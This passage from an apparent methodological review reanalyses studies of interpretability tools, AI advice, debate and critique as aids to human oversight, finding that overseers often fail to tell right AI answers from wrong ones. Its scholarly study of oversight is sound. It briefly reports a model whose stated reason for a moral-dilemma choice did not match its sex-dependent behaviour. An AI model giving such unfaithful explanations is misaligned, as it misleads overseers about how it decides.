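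The rise from 60% to 67% in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues is a difference of 0.30 in log odds. The two studies therefore found almost the same benefit from the 2017 method. They reached opposite conclusions about whether it helped, mainly because only one of the results was statistically significant.

Fel and colleagues also report that ViT, a vision transformer, was the hardest of the three networks to interpret. However, their statistical model assumes that visualizations help equally with every network, so under that model ViT was harder by the same amount for people who saw no visualizations. The photographs for ViT may have been harder to judge by common sense.

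The researchers excluded 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance. If everyone had guessed at random, only about six (3%) would have scored that low, so some of the 17 had probably misunderstood the question and kept choosing the wrong copy. Excluding a participant makes MACO look better if that person was in a MACO group and worse if they were in the control group.

MACO could also have helped simply by revealing the name of the class. Once participants recognise a peacock in the synthetic image, they can pick the copy in which the peacock is easier to see. A group given only the word "peacock" might have done as well. Comparing the MACO group with that group would show whether the images reveal anything more about the network.

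### Nine networks and no control group

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether people find the units of larger and newer networks easier to understand. More than 1,900 crowd workers did the task with two different photographs for 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time on every network. None of the networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

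The researchers used 50% as the baseline and had no group without examples. That is reasonable for GoogLeNet, because Borowski and colleagues had used a version of the same network and found scores close to chance. But the test photographs are those that activate each network's own units most and least, so they differ between networks, and some pairs may be easier to guess than others.

Suppose people would score 50% on one network and 60% on another without examples, and 80% on both with them. The examples add 30 points for the first network but only 20 for the second. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel treated ten points as the smallest difference that matters in practice when planning the study, and a baseline gap of this size could hide a difference that large. The cue model is less sensitive to the baseline here, giving 80% for the first set of examples alone and 79% for the second.

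The study can show that people given examples predict the units of newer networks no better than those of GoogLeNet, but not that the examples are equally informative for all nine networks. For each network, a small group of participants who saw no examples would have been enough to check this.

Another of its findings can be interpreted without a control group. For two networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores with photographs as examples fell sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. If people are right only about half the time with synthetic images, prior knowledge and the images together helped them very little, unless prior knowledge misled them and the images made up for it.

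These results also limit what we can conclude from the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues reported. Their participants could tell the photographs that a unit responds to most from those it responds to least, but this does not show that they could predict how the unit would respond to an ordinary picture.

### Finding planted flaws

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tests whether synthetic images can help people discover a flaw in an image classifier. One network, for example, labels pictures as cicadas if they contain a fork. Participants saw images that a tool had generated from the network, then tried to pick which of eight features caused the error.

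The experiment had 1,000 participants, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each used a different tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Everyone answered questions about the same 12 flaws. No group worked without a tool, so the only baseline is the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives 49% as the best score from this experiment. The original paper emphasises that even the best tools helped people less than half the time, but people had to choose among eight options. With that many options, 49% corresponds to a d' of about 1.3, which would give 82% in a two-option test. That is as high as the experts' score with synthetic images in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

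Some of this ability may be prior knowledge. The table shows how the estimates change if people without a tool would have scored more than 12.5%:

| Assumed score without a tool | Gain in points | Normalized gain | Tool alone, as a two-option score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 36.5 | 0.42 | 82% |
| 20% | 29 | 0.36 | 81% |
| 30% | 19 | 0.27 | 78% |

The gain in points falls by almost half from the first row to the last, but the estimate for the tool alone hardly changes, because the squared d' values are additive.

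The last column assumes, however, that people have genuine hunches about the right answer. They might do better than 12.5% only because some of the wrong options are silly. With four silly options, as in the loan example, the test would in effect have four options, and people would score 25% without a tool. A score of 49% would then correspond to a d' of only 0.81, or 72% with two options. If the 25% came from genuine hunches, the estimate would stay at 80%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which options people choose without a tool, not just how often they are right.

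The average also combines very different flaws. None of the tools worked on the four flaws that respond to a visual style, such as wood grain. If people were guessing on those four, an average of 49% means they got about 67% right on the other eight. Converted to two-option scores, those results would be 91% for the eight flaws and 50% for the four, or 77% on average.

Comparisons between the tools are more reliable because all groups faced the same 12 flaws, so prior knowledge should have helped them about equally. For a single flaw, the margin of error is about ten points either way, but averages over all 12 are more precise.

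The least successful tools could serve as rough placebos if their images weren't misleading. Three of them, including two versions of feature visualization, produced images that gave people little or no help. Subtracting their score on each flaw from the best tool's score would estimate the best tool's contribution better than subtracting 12.5%.

Casper and colleagues report that one competition entry beat the earlier record. Entrants also had to name four secret flaws in their own words. The five teams got 15 of 20 answers right, and two teams found all four.

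These free-form answers have no defined chance level, but prior knowledge can't explain most of them. A fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut had triggered earlier flaws, so a spoon and a carrot, two of the secret triggers, were natural guesses. But hardly anyone would guess without evidence that a chair makes a network classify an image as a salmon, and four of the five teams found that flaw. The entrants could use any method they liked, though, so their success reflects their whole approach, not just one tool.

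### Choosing among four explanations

In the studies so far, people predicted what activates a unit or looked for a flaw. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked in *HIVE* whether explanations help people recognise when a model is right. Nearly 1,000 participants evaluated four methods. Two produce heatmaps, and the other two match parts of the picture with patches from training images, for instance one bird's wing with another's.

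In the main task, participants saw a photograph and four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct prediction. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes and used bird species that most people can't tell apart, so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

The 25% baseline is sound here because, with the names hidden and the explanations removed, the four predictions would look the same and nobody could do better than guess. Participants were right about 40% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 0.52, or 64% in a two-option test, so the explanations did convey something. Kim and colleagues rightly conclude, though, that people struggle to tell right predictions from wrong ones with these explanations.

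It is less clear what the explanations conveyed. Methods that match image patches show people parts of other birds. Participants could compare those birds with the one being classified and choose the most similar, without learning how the model works. A simpler alternative would be to show one ordinary photograph of each predicted species. If people also scored 40% with those photographs, as they did with the matching patches, the patches would have added nothing beyond the photographs.

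### Convincing explanations for wrong predictions

In a second task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In signal detection terms, this is a false-alarm rate. To calculate d' and c, one also needs the hit rate, the share of explanations for right predictions that people found convincing:

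| Hit rate | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| 80% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| 90% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

If people discriminated as well in this task as when they chose among four explanations, the hit rate would be about 78% and c about −0.51. A lower hit rate would suggest that people judge explanations better when they can compare several side by side. The 60% covers several methods, so the values for any one method could differ considerably.

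In every row, participants lean towards yes. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and write that explanations engender trust even in incorrect predictions. But the 60% isn't enough to establish that the explanations caused the leaning, because people may accept most of an image classifier's predictions anyway. In Cai and colleagues' study, AI judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers before they saw any explanation. To measure how explanations affect trust, researchers would need a group that judges the same predictions without explanations.

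Participants valued the explanations, even though they still chose the wrong prediction 60% of the time when using them. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was between 6.2 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

### Which conclusions stand

Some newer studies still have incomplete baselines. For example, every group in the 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues saw a heatmap. The table summarizes the older studies.

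| Study | Baseline | Reported conclusion | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | No examples, and photographs | Photographs are more helpful than synthetic images | Yes, for photographs with extreme activations |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | No examples, other kinds of example, and simple rules | Synthetic images have no substantial advantage over simpler examples | Yes. It is less certain that they help at all |
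| Fel and colleagues | No visualizations | MACO helps people, and the 2017 method does not | Yes for MACO. The 2017 method may well have a small benefit |
| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023 | Random guessing (50%) | Larger and newer networks are no easier to interpret | Only if people without examples would score about the same on every network |
| *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* | Random guessing (12.5%) | Some tools help people find flaws, but none reliably | Yes, but the size of the benefit is uncertain |
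| Kim and colleagues, four explanations | Random guessing (25%), with class names hidden | People struggle to identify the correct prediction | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues, one explanation | None for the 60% | Explanations create trust in wrong predictions | Unproven without a group that judges predictions alone |

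## Reanalysis of studies in which people check an AI's answers

Research on AI advice usually covers both right and wrong answers, so d' and c can be calculated. The 60% that Kim and colleagues reported is for wrong predictions alone, which isn't enough to calculate either measure.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection task, in which a person has to detect an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs. Berger and colleagues apply this idea to advice. They count accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. A positive c then means that people lean towards rejecting advice. (Counting the AI's errors as the signal would give the same d' but reverse the sign of c.)

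### When people disagree with the AI

Berger and colleagues gathered ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Only these cases show whether people take the AI's advice, because people who already agree with it have no answer to change.

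When the AI was right in a disagreement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so the false-alarm rate was 20%. From these rates,

*d'* = *z*(0.34) − *z*(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

*c* = −(−0.41 − 0.84)/2 = 0.63.

People could barely tell good advice from bad, and they leaned strongly towards their own answer. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so this leaning was expensive. The next table keeps d' at 0.43 and changes only the readiness to accept advice:

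| How people settle disagreements | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy on disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep their own answer | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| As they did (*c* = 0.63) | 34% | 20% | 52% |
| No leaning (*c* = 0) | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Best possible cut-off (*c* = −1.12) | 91% | 82% | 63% |
| Always take the AI's answer | 100% | 100% | 62% |

Removing the leaning would raise accuracy on disagreements by more than six points, or about two points across all cases. But even with the best cut-off, people would be only about one point more accurate than if they always followed the AI, so an overseer with a d' of 0.43 adds very little.

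Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. These tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right and 53% of those in which it was wrong, which gives a d' of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. They distinguished right AI answers from wrong ones about as well as the people who had seen the advice, and nearly all of their advantage over those people came from not leaning towards the first person's answer.

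The comparison is a little unfair to the people who took advice, because a tiebreaker looks at the case afresh, while someone reconsidering an answer has already used much of what they know. Still, the tiebreakers were more accurate, and the procedure beat ordinary advice by 4.5 points on average across all cases (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). It needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

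### How much did the advice add?

Acceptance rates alone do not show how much the tool contributes. Berger and colleagues' estimates imply that advice made people about 5.5 percentage points more accurate on cases the AI got right and 5.3 points less accurate on cases it got wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the net gain was about three points. If the AI had been right half the time, the same two effects would have nearly cancelled out.

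The AI's advice mostly changed people's bias toward agreeing with it. Without advice, people gave the same answer as the AI in about 73% of the cases it got right and 43% of those it got wrong. With advice, the figures were about 78% and 49%. If agreeing with the AI counts as a "yes" response, d' (how well people's agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones) was about 0.8 both times, while c (response bias, with lower values meaning a stronger tendency to agree) fell from about −0.22 to −0.37.

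These effects are also smaller than the acceptance rates suggest. People initially disagreed with the AI in 27% of the cases it got right. If they had switched to its answer in 34% of those disagreements, accuracy on the cases the AI got right would have risen by 9 points, not 5.5. This may be because some people who initially agreed with the AI switched to a different answer. Berger and colleagues assume in their model that nobody does this.

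Another reason is how they estimated acceptance in four of the ten datasets, where different people answered with and without advice. For each case, they compared the two groups' answers and set the acceptance rate to zero if the group with advice agreed with the AI less often. Chance differences therefore count only when the group with advice agreed more often. In the hotel review dataset, only five people per group judged each review. If each person had a 50% chance of agreeing with the AI and the advice had no effect, the method would still give an acceptance rate of about 19%.

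The changes in accuracy imply that people accepted about 20% of right advice and 9% of wrong advice. These rates give a d' of 0.47, almost the same as before, but raise c to about 1.1. The finding that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong therefore seems fairly secure, but the strength of their tendency to reject advice is much less certain.

### Sixteen conditions with explanations

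Four of the datasets include a total of 16 conditions that Berger and colleagues class as explainable AI, with over 50,000 decisions. They found no clear overall pattern in d' or c in these conditions. Explanations would raise d' if they helped people see when the AI is wrong, and would lower c if they made people more trusting.

Only 12 of the 16 conditions showed participants both the AI's answer (its label) and an explanation. Three showed an explanation without the label, so participants had no advice to accept or reject. The remaining condition showed the label and a statement of the AI's accuracy, but no explanation.

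Whether people saw the AI's answer also affects the comparison with the tiebreaker procedure, which did better than people in 11 of the 16 conditions. In three of those 11, people had not seen the AI's answer, although the procedure uses it. In the 13 conditions where people saw the answer, the procedure did better in eight, worse in three and about equally well in two.

One of the four datasets comes from 116 clinicians who diagnosed the same skin lesions three times: first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation as well. The explanations always came last, so practice should have made them seem more helpful than they were. Even so, Berger and colleagues found no improvement over the AI's diagnosis alone.

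Yao's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (2026), included a control condition in which participants judged short news items true or false twice, with no advice in between. AI assistance did not improve accuracy overall. When the AI was wrong, participants' final answers agreed with it about 61% of the time, whether they saw only its prediction or also saw the words that SHAP identified as important. This figure includes people who held the wrong answer from the start, so it is not a false-alarm rate in Berger and colleagues' sense. One variant of the explanation lowered agreement with wrong advice, but it may also have lowered agreement with right advice, as a change in c would. The AI was wrong on few items, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

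The recommendation may do more to shift people's leanings than the explanation does. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, one group could explore the evidence for and against a theme but got no recommendation. Its c was 0.09 lower than that of unaided participants, a difference that could be chance, while c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that got recommendations. The group without recommendations also took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

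### Hotel reviews

The hotel review dataset is the best one for separating the effect of the AI's label from the effect of its explanation. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or written to deceive. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. The AI, a simple model that weighs individual words, was right 87% of the time.

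| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Label and a heatmap of the ten most important words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guo and colleagues reanalysed this experiment and estimated the behavioral value of the explanations, meaning their effect on people's own accuracy. They report gains of 10 points for heatmaps, 8 for the similar reviews and 7 for heatmaps that highlighted ten random words. These gains may have come from the label, since people who saw nothing were right only half the time.

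But the gains match the second row of the table, not the first. The heatmap group scored 10.6 points higher than people who saw only the label, and the group with similar reviews scored 7.8 points higher. Guo and colleagues also define the behavioral value as the effect of giving an explanation to someone who already has the prediction. Both sides of their comparison therefore almost certainly included the label, so the label alone cannot account for the gains.

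It does account for them indirectly. The random heatmaps contained no information about the AI, yet they produced about two-thirds as much gain as real ones. They seem to have made people more willing to follow the label, and on this task following it more often is enough to raise accuracy.

If people agree with the AI on a share *t* of reviews, regardless of whether it is right, their expected accuracy is

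0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*).

Lai and Tan report *t*, which they call trust, for both kinds of heatmap:

| Heatmap shown with the label | Agreement with the AI | Expected accuracy if people follow it blindly | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.4% | 67% | about 69% |
| Real | 78.7% | 71% | 72.5% |

Both groups did slightly better than blind followers. Agreement and accuracy together determine the hit rate (how often people followed the AI on reviews it got right) and the false-alarm rate (how often they followed it on reviews it got wrong). With real heatmaps, these rates were 79% and 74%. With random heatmaps, they were about 74% and 67%. In both cases d' is only about 0.2.

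People agreed with the AI more often when they saw real heatmaps, and Lai and Tan conclude from this that people can interpret valuable information in them, beyond a placebo effect. The real heatmaps were evidently more persuasive, perhaps because they highlighted more sensible words. But there is no sign that they helped people recognise the AI's mistakes, which an overseer would need them to do. The difference of 3 or 4 points in accuracy between the two kinds of heatmap is also uncertain, with a margin of error of at least 3 points.

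A single sentence about the AI's accuracy helped participants at least as much as any explanation. When Lai and Tan falsely told participants that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, participants were still significantly more accurate than with the label alone. The benefit disappeared when the statement added that the AI would be "correct 5 out of 10 times", which apparently made people realise what the percentage meant.

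The conditions without a label best show what the explanations themselves convey. Lai and Tan found that two kinds of highlighting raised accuracy slightly but significantly, while the similar reviews did not. Comparing these groups with Berger and colleagues' tiebreaker procedure implies scores of about 57% for heatmaps, 56% for plain highlighting and 54% for similar reviews. The best explanation therefore added around six points to the unaided 51.1%. Some of that gain could come from closer attention to the text, because no group saw random heatmaps without a label.

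Participants may have learned even this much from the three practice reviews. One deceptive example had the word "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for the same pattern in later reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that the gain would not have occurred without such examples, and suggest tutorials that teach people what the highlighted words mean.

Guo and colleagues' calculations also suggest that people left much of the information unused. An ideal observer who saw only the heatmap or the similar reviews would capture 40% to 50% of the value in the full text. Taken at face value, their rounded figures imply that this observer would be 70% to 75% accurate, well above the 57% that people reached with both the heatmap and the text. The comparison is rough because the published data did not include the original explanations, so Guo and colleagues had to recreate them.

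### Reviews of beer and books

People are very good at telling whether a review is positive, though they are very poor at spotting fake hotel reviews. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used the easier task to test whether a person and an AI of similar accuracy could do better together than either alone. The pairs did do better, but adding explanations did not increase the benefit and made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

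In all the explanation conditions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, and in the comparison group, people saw the AI's label and its confidence. Some explanations highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, others also highlighted words for the opposite answer, and in one version a human expert chose the words. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and none clearly improved it.

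Guo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of new information. For an ideal observer who already had people's own decisions, most of the explanations added almost nothing. People can read for themselves that a reviewer hated a beer, so pointing to the word "awful" adds little. In the hotel task, by contrast, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted the disappointing results on beer and books.

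The change in bias offers a second explanation, which fits the random heatmaps better. Suppose that an explanation makes people 10 points more likely to accept the AI's answer in every disagreement, whether or not it is right. If people and the AI make independent errors, the effect depends on who tends to be right when they disagree:

| | Hotel reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone | 51% | 88% |
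| Accuracy of the AI | 87% | 84% |
| AI right, person wrong | 43% of cases | 10% of cases |
| AI wrong, person right | 7% of cases | 14% of cases |
| Effect of accepting 10 points more advice | +3.6 points | −0.4 points |

The same explanation would look useful only in the first study, although it had the same effect on people's behaviour in both. Both accounts could be true at once. A researcher could tell them apart by repeating the book task with random highlighting, which should raise acceptance if the change in bias is the main effect.

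The beer and book studies also include few cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases that matter most for oversight. Each study used 50 reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of them, so it was wrong on eight. About 90 to 100 people judged these reviews in each condition, but adding people cannot make up for having so few items.

### The meta-analysis

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations brought no significant improvement, but they misstate its size as 370 studies. The meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Many experiments contributed several effects, for instance by testing several kinds of AI support against the same control group.

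Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI support did much better than people alone (a standardised difference of 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23). They found no significant effect of explanations on either difference. This analysis mostly compares experiments with different tasks and participants, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that adds explanations at random. The lack of a significant effect also does not show that explanations never help.

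Vaccaro and colleagues' figure of 0.64 may overstate how much better people do with an AI than alone, because they found signs of publication bias in this comparison. Much of the benefit could also come from people copying an AI that is better than they are. The benefit was larger (0.74) when the AI outperformed people, and in those cases the AI would have done better still on its own.

Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, show how much people's own knowledge matters. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Assuming that people's errors were independent of the AI's and that each question had two possible answers, people were right in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI on the hotel reviews.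 They would have been right in 69% if they had always sided with the AI. On the birds, they were right in about 86% of disagreements, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

So people can be good at judging advice when they are good at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this explains why, in their data, people and AI systems generally did better together than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers, because people seem worst at knowing when to disagree with such systems.

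People who see an AI's explanations may do better if they also get feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. They compared the performance of people with AI support to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With explanations but no feedback, people with AI support did clearly worse (−0.31, from 148 effects). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30, from 24 effects), although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

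They suggest that people can't tell from an explanation whether to trust the AI until they have seen some outcomes. That is plausible, but none of the papers varied feedback experimentally, and the studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. In the book and beer experiments, for example, participants who received explanations and immediate feedback outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but those who got no explanations did just as well. So explanations combined with feedback can get a positive score even when the explanations contribute nothing. An experiment with four groups (explanations only, feedback only, both, and neither) would show whether explanations help only when people also get feedback.

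### Debate and critique

Critique and debate are meant to help people who cannot judge an answer on their own. In critique, an AI points out flaws in an answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right.

A debate works like a two-option forced choice, so a general willingness to trust AI does not favour either answer. Judges may still prefer the debater who speaks first or writes more.

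The best-known experiment is by Khan and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Language models that had read a story debated questions about it in front of judges who had not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. The experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues also had a score without assistance, and they make a useful comparison:

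| Experiment | Without assistance | With assistance | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, research assistant for checking sentences | 69.3% | 73.3% | 4 points | 0.13 |
| Recchia and colleagues, language model for specialist questions | 55% | 71% | 16 points | 0.36 |
| Khan and colleagues, debate about a story | 60% | 88% | 28 points | 0.70 |

Prior knowledge explains little of the judges' accuracy after debates. Under the cue model, a judge with no prior knowledge would be right about 87% of the time after the same debates. By this estimate, debate contributes far more than explanations did in any of the studies above.

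It is less clear that the debating itself caused the improvement. The judges could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it. Judges might have done nearly as well if they had seen the same quotations without any arguments, or if they had had a few minutes to search the text. The 60% baseline is right for an overseer who has no access to the evidence, but too low for one who can look things up.

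On the specialist questions, participants would have done even better by always accepting the language model's answer, so their result isn't evidence that they caught its mistakes. A debate between two opposing models is a better test of judgement because there is no single answer to copy. But a developer who wants to use debate will usually have a model that already prefers one answer, and should check whether the judges are right more often than that model.

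Critique brings back the problem of bias, because the reviewer again has to accept or reject one answer. Suppose reviewers reject 50% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones on their own, and 70% of wrong answers and 38% of right ones with an AI critic. They catch 40% more errors with the critic but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since d' is about 0.84 before and 0.83 after. A critic that found fault with everything could produce this result. Researchers who test critique should include plenty of correct answers, have the critic criticize those too, and report how often reviewers reject them. Critiques written for different answers could serve as a placebo.

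The score without assistance matters even more when judges have strong prior beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Judges were about ten points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, and people with mainstream beliefs benefited more than sceptics. The advantage over no assistance could be larger or smaller, since a single adviser who argues for a false claim can leave judges less accurate than they were before.

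Such judges may start below chance. Suppose sceptics judge 30% of the claims correctly alone and 45% after a debate. The debate helps them, although they still do worse than guessing. The cue formula does not apply here, because these people would do better to reverse their own beliefs. If they gave their beliefs and the debate equal weight, someone with no opinion would judge about 64% of the claims correctly after the same debate.

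## Evaluators that are language models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models' explanations by having five evaluators each predict 7,000 answers per model, once with an explanation and once without. At a minute per prediction, people would have needed 21,000 hours to make these predictions, which totaled about 1.26 million. Researchers therefore increasingly use language models as evaluators, an approach they call automated simulatability.

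Human evaluators remember questions they have already answered, which can distort comparisons between conditions. A language model retains nothing from one session to the next unless the researcher arranges otherwise, so the same model can answer the same question with the tool, without it and with a placebo, without practice or carry-over effects.

However, using language models as evaluators makes the problem of prior knowledge worse. A language model is trained on many film reviews and exam questions, so it can often give the right answer and nearly always the usual one. Developers also train different models on similar text, so an evaluator may make the same mistakes as the model it has to predict. Running one model a thousand times still tests only one evaluator, and using several models helps less than one might hope. When Poché and colleagues used four as evaluators, three of them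 agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions.

### Do the evaluators use the explanations?

Poché and colleagues took six collections of labelled text, including news articles, film reviews and short biographies sorted by profession, and chose an existing classifier for each. The evaluators, which had up to 15 billion parameters, predicted the classifier's output for one new text at a time. The classifier had labelled about half of these texts wrongly. All evaluators saw the names of the possible labels. In most conditions they also saw 20 other texts with the classifier's outputs, and in some they saw explanations.

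Some explanations were lists of words describing "concepts", researchers' term for patterns in the classifier's internal activity. Others marked the words in a text that most influenced the decision, or gave a justification written by another language model.

Three of the four evaluators averaged about 64% to 68% whatever they were shown. Concepts typically added one to three points. Marking important words significantly improved the results of only one evaluator, and written justifications didn't significantly improve any evaluator's results. The fourth evaluator, Llama 3.1, did significantly worse with most of the explanations.

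Individual predictions also changed little. Any two conditions led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of the texts, even when one condition provided only the label names. With only the label names, evaluators scored above 70% on several datasets. To score that high, an evaluator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, or half of them if it matches only 90% of the classifier's correct outputs.

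Poché and colleagues suspect that evaluators take a shortcut by labelling the text themselves, and that the explanation makes only a small difference. Small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information. But the 20 examples barely raised scores, even though they showed directly how the classifier behaved, including its errors, and this supports the shortcut account. An evaluator that learns so little from examples is poorly suited to measuring how much can be learned from explanations.

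The content of the explanations also mattered little. To explain the label "dentist", one method listed "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as supporting concepts, while another listed academic words, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", as evidence against it. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one evaluator averaged 71.2% with either method, presumably because it had already learned what a dentist is.

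### An explanation that only names the label

Replacing the label names with "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on blocks the shortcut until the evaluator works out which class contains the dentists. Some of the same researchers introduced this method in an earlier framework, ConSim.

But an explanation can then help the evaluator just by revealing which class each label stands for, a problem called label leakage. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that contains only the name of the predicted class. The evaluator can learn from it that Class 0 means "surgeon", but nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

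| Explanation | Gain with label names visible | Gain with label names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 0.2 points | 13.8 points |
| Best real method | at most about 2 points | about 11.6 points |

When names were hidden, the empty explanation beat every real method. The 11.6 follows from its published lead of 2.2 points over the best real method. The gains in the last column are large partly because, in a third of the comparisons, evaluators without an explanation also had no examples, so they could only guess which class was which.

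The best real method may still have conveyed something about the classifier. But an evaluator could have gained all of the method's 11.6 points by decoding the labels, and we can't tell from the scores whether it did. Removing the class names from the explanations would not prevent this, because "teeth" identifies the dentists just as well.

A researcher could give the key to both groups, but that would be the same as showing them the label names, and evaluators could again rely on prior knowledge. Neither version of the test works on easy tasks, so Poché and colleagues advise using harder tasks and including extra items that the classifier got wrong. For example, if the classifier got 80% of the items wrong, an evaluator that always gave the true label would score only 20%.

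They recommend that, whenever the names are hidden, researchers include an explanation that only leaks the labels and check that the real explanations beat it. They also recommend using several evaluators, reporting each one's results separately, repeating the test often enough for stable estimates, and publishing the size of each effect along with its significance.

Poché and colleagues advise favouring better language models as evaluators. A better model may interpret explanations more accurately, but it also starts with more knowledge, so the explanations can add less. They tested only fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so their results may not hold for the strongest current models.

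### Explanations from a different model

Mayne and colleagues reduced the shortcut by choosing cases whose true answer is hard to know, such as whether a patient's breast cancer will recur. Their seven datasets also cover heart disease, diabetes, employee turnover and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They looked for pairs of cases that differed in at most two features, such as two patients who differ only in age and blood pressure. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases came from real data, because invented changes can produce patients who make no medical sense.

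The evaluators saw the model's answer to the first case, so even without an explanation they could predict that the model would give the same answer to the second. The comparison is therefore demanding, because the explanation has to add something beyond the model's answer to a very similar case.

Explanations corrected between 11.0% and 36.5% of the evaluators' errors, a measure called normalized gain. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so an evaluator that relied on the explanation would have made the wrong prediction.

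A plausible explanation could help evaluators by making them think harder about the case, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. They used evaluators from outside both models' families.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remained |
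|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, and all five confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from models rereading their own reasoning before they explain an answer, but the Gemma models don't reason beforehand and still showed an advantage.

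The last column better shows what these explanations contribute. About nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the one being explained. If evaluators were right about 70% of the time without explanations, as the published gains suggest, the explained model's knowledge of itself added only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to their accuracy.

The other nine-tenths still has some value. Models may weigh age and blood pressure similarly, so that one model's reasons describe another's fairly well. But a user could get this part from any capable model, and an evaluator could perhaps get some of it by writing its own explanation before predicting. Mayne and colleagues report that their main conclusion also holds with other baselines.

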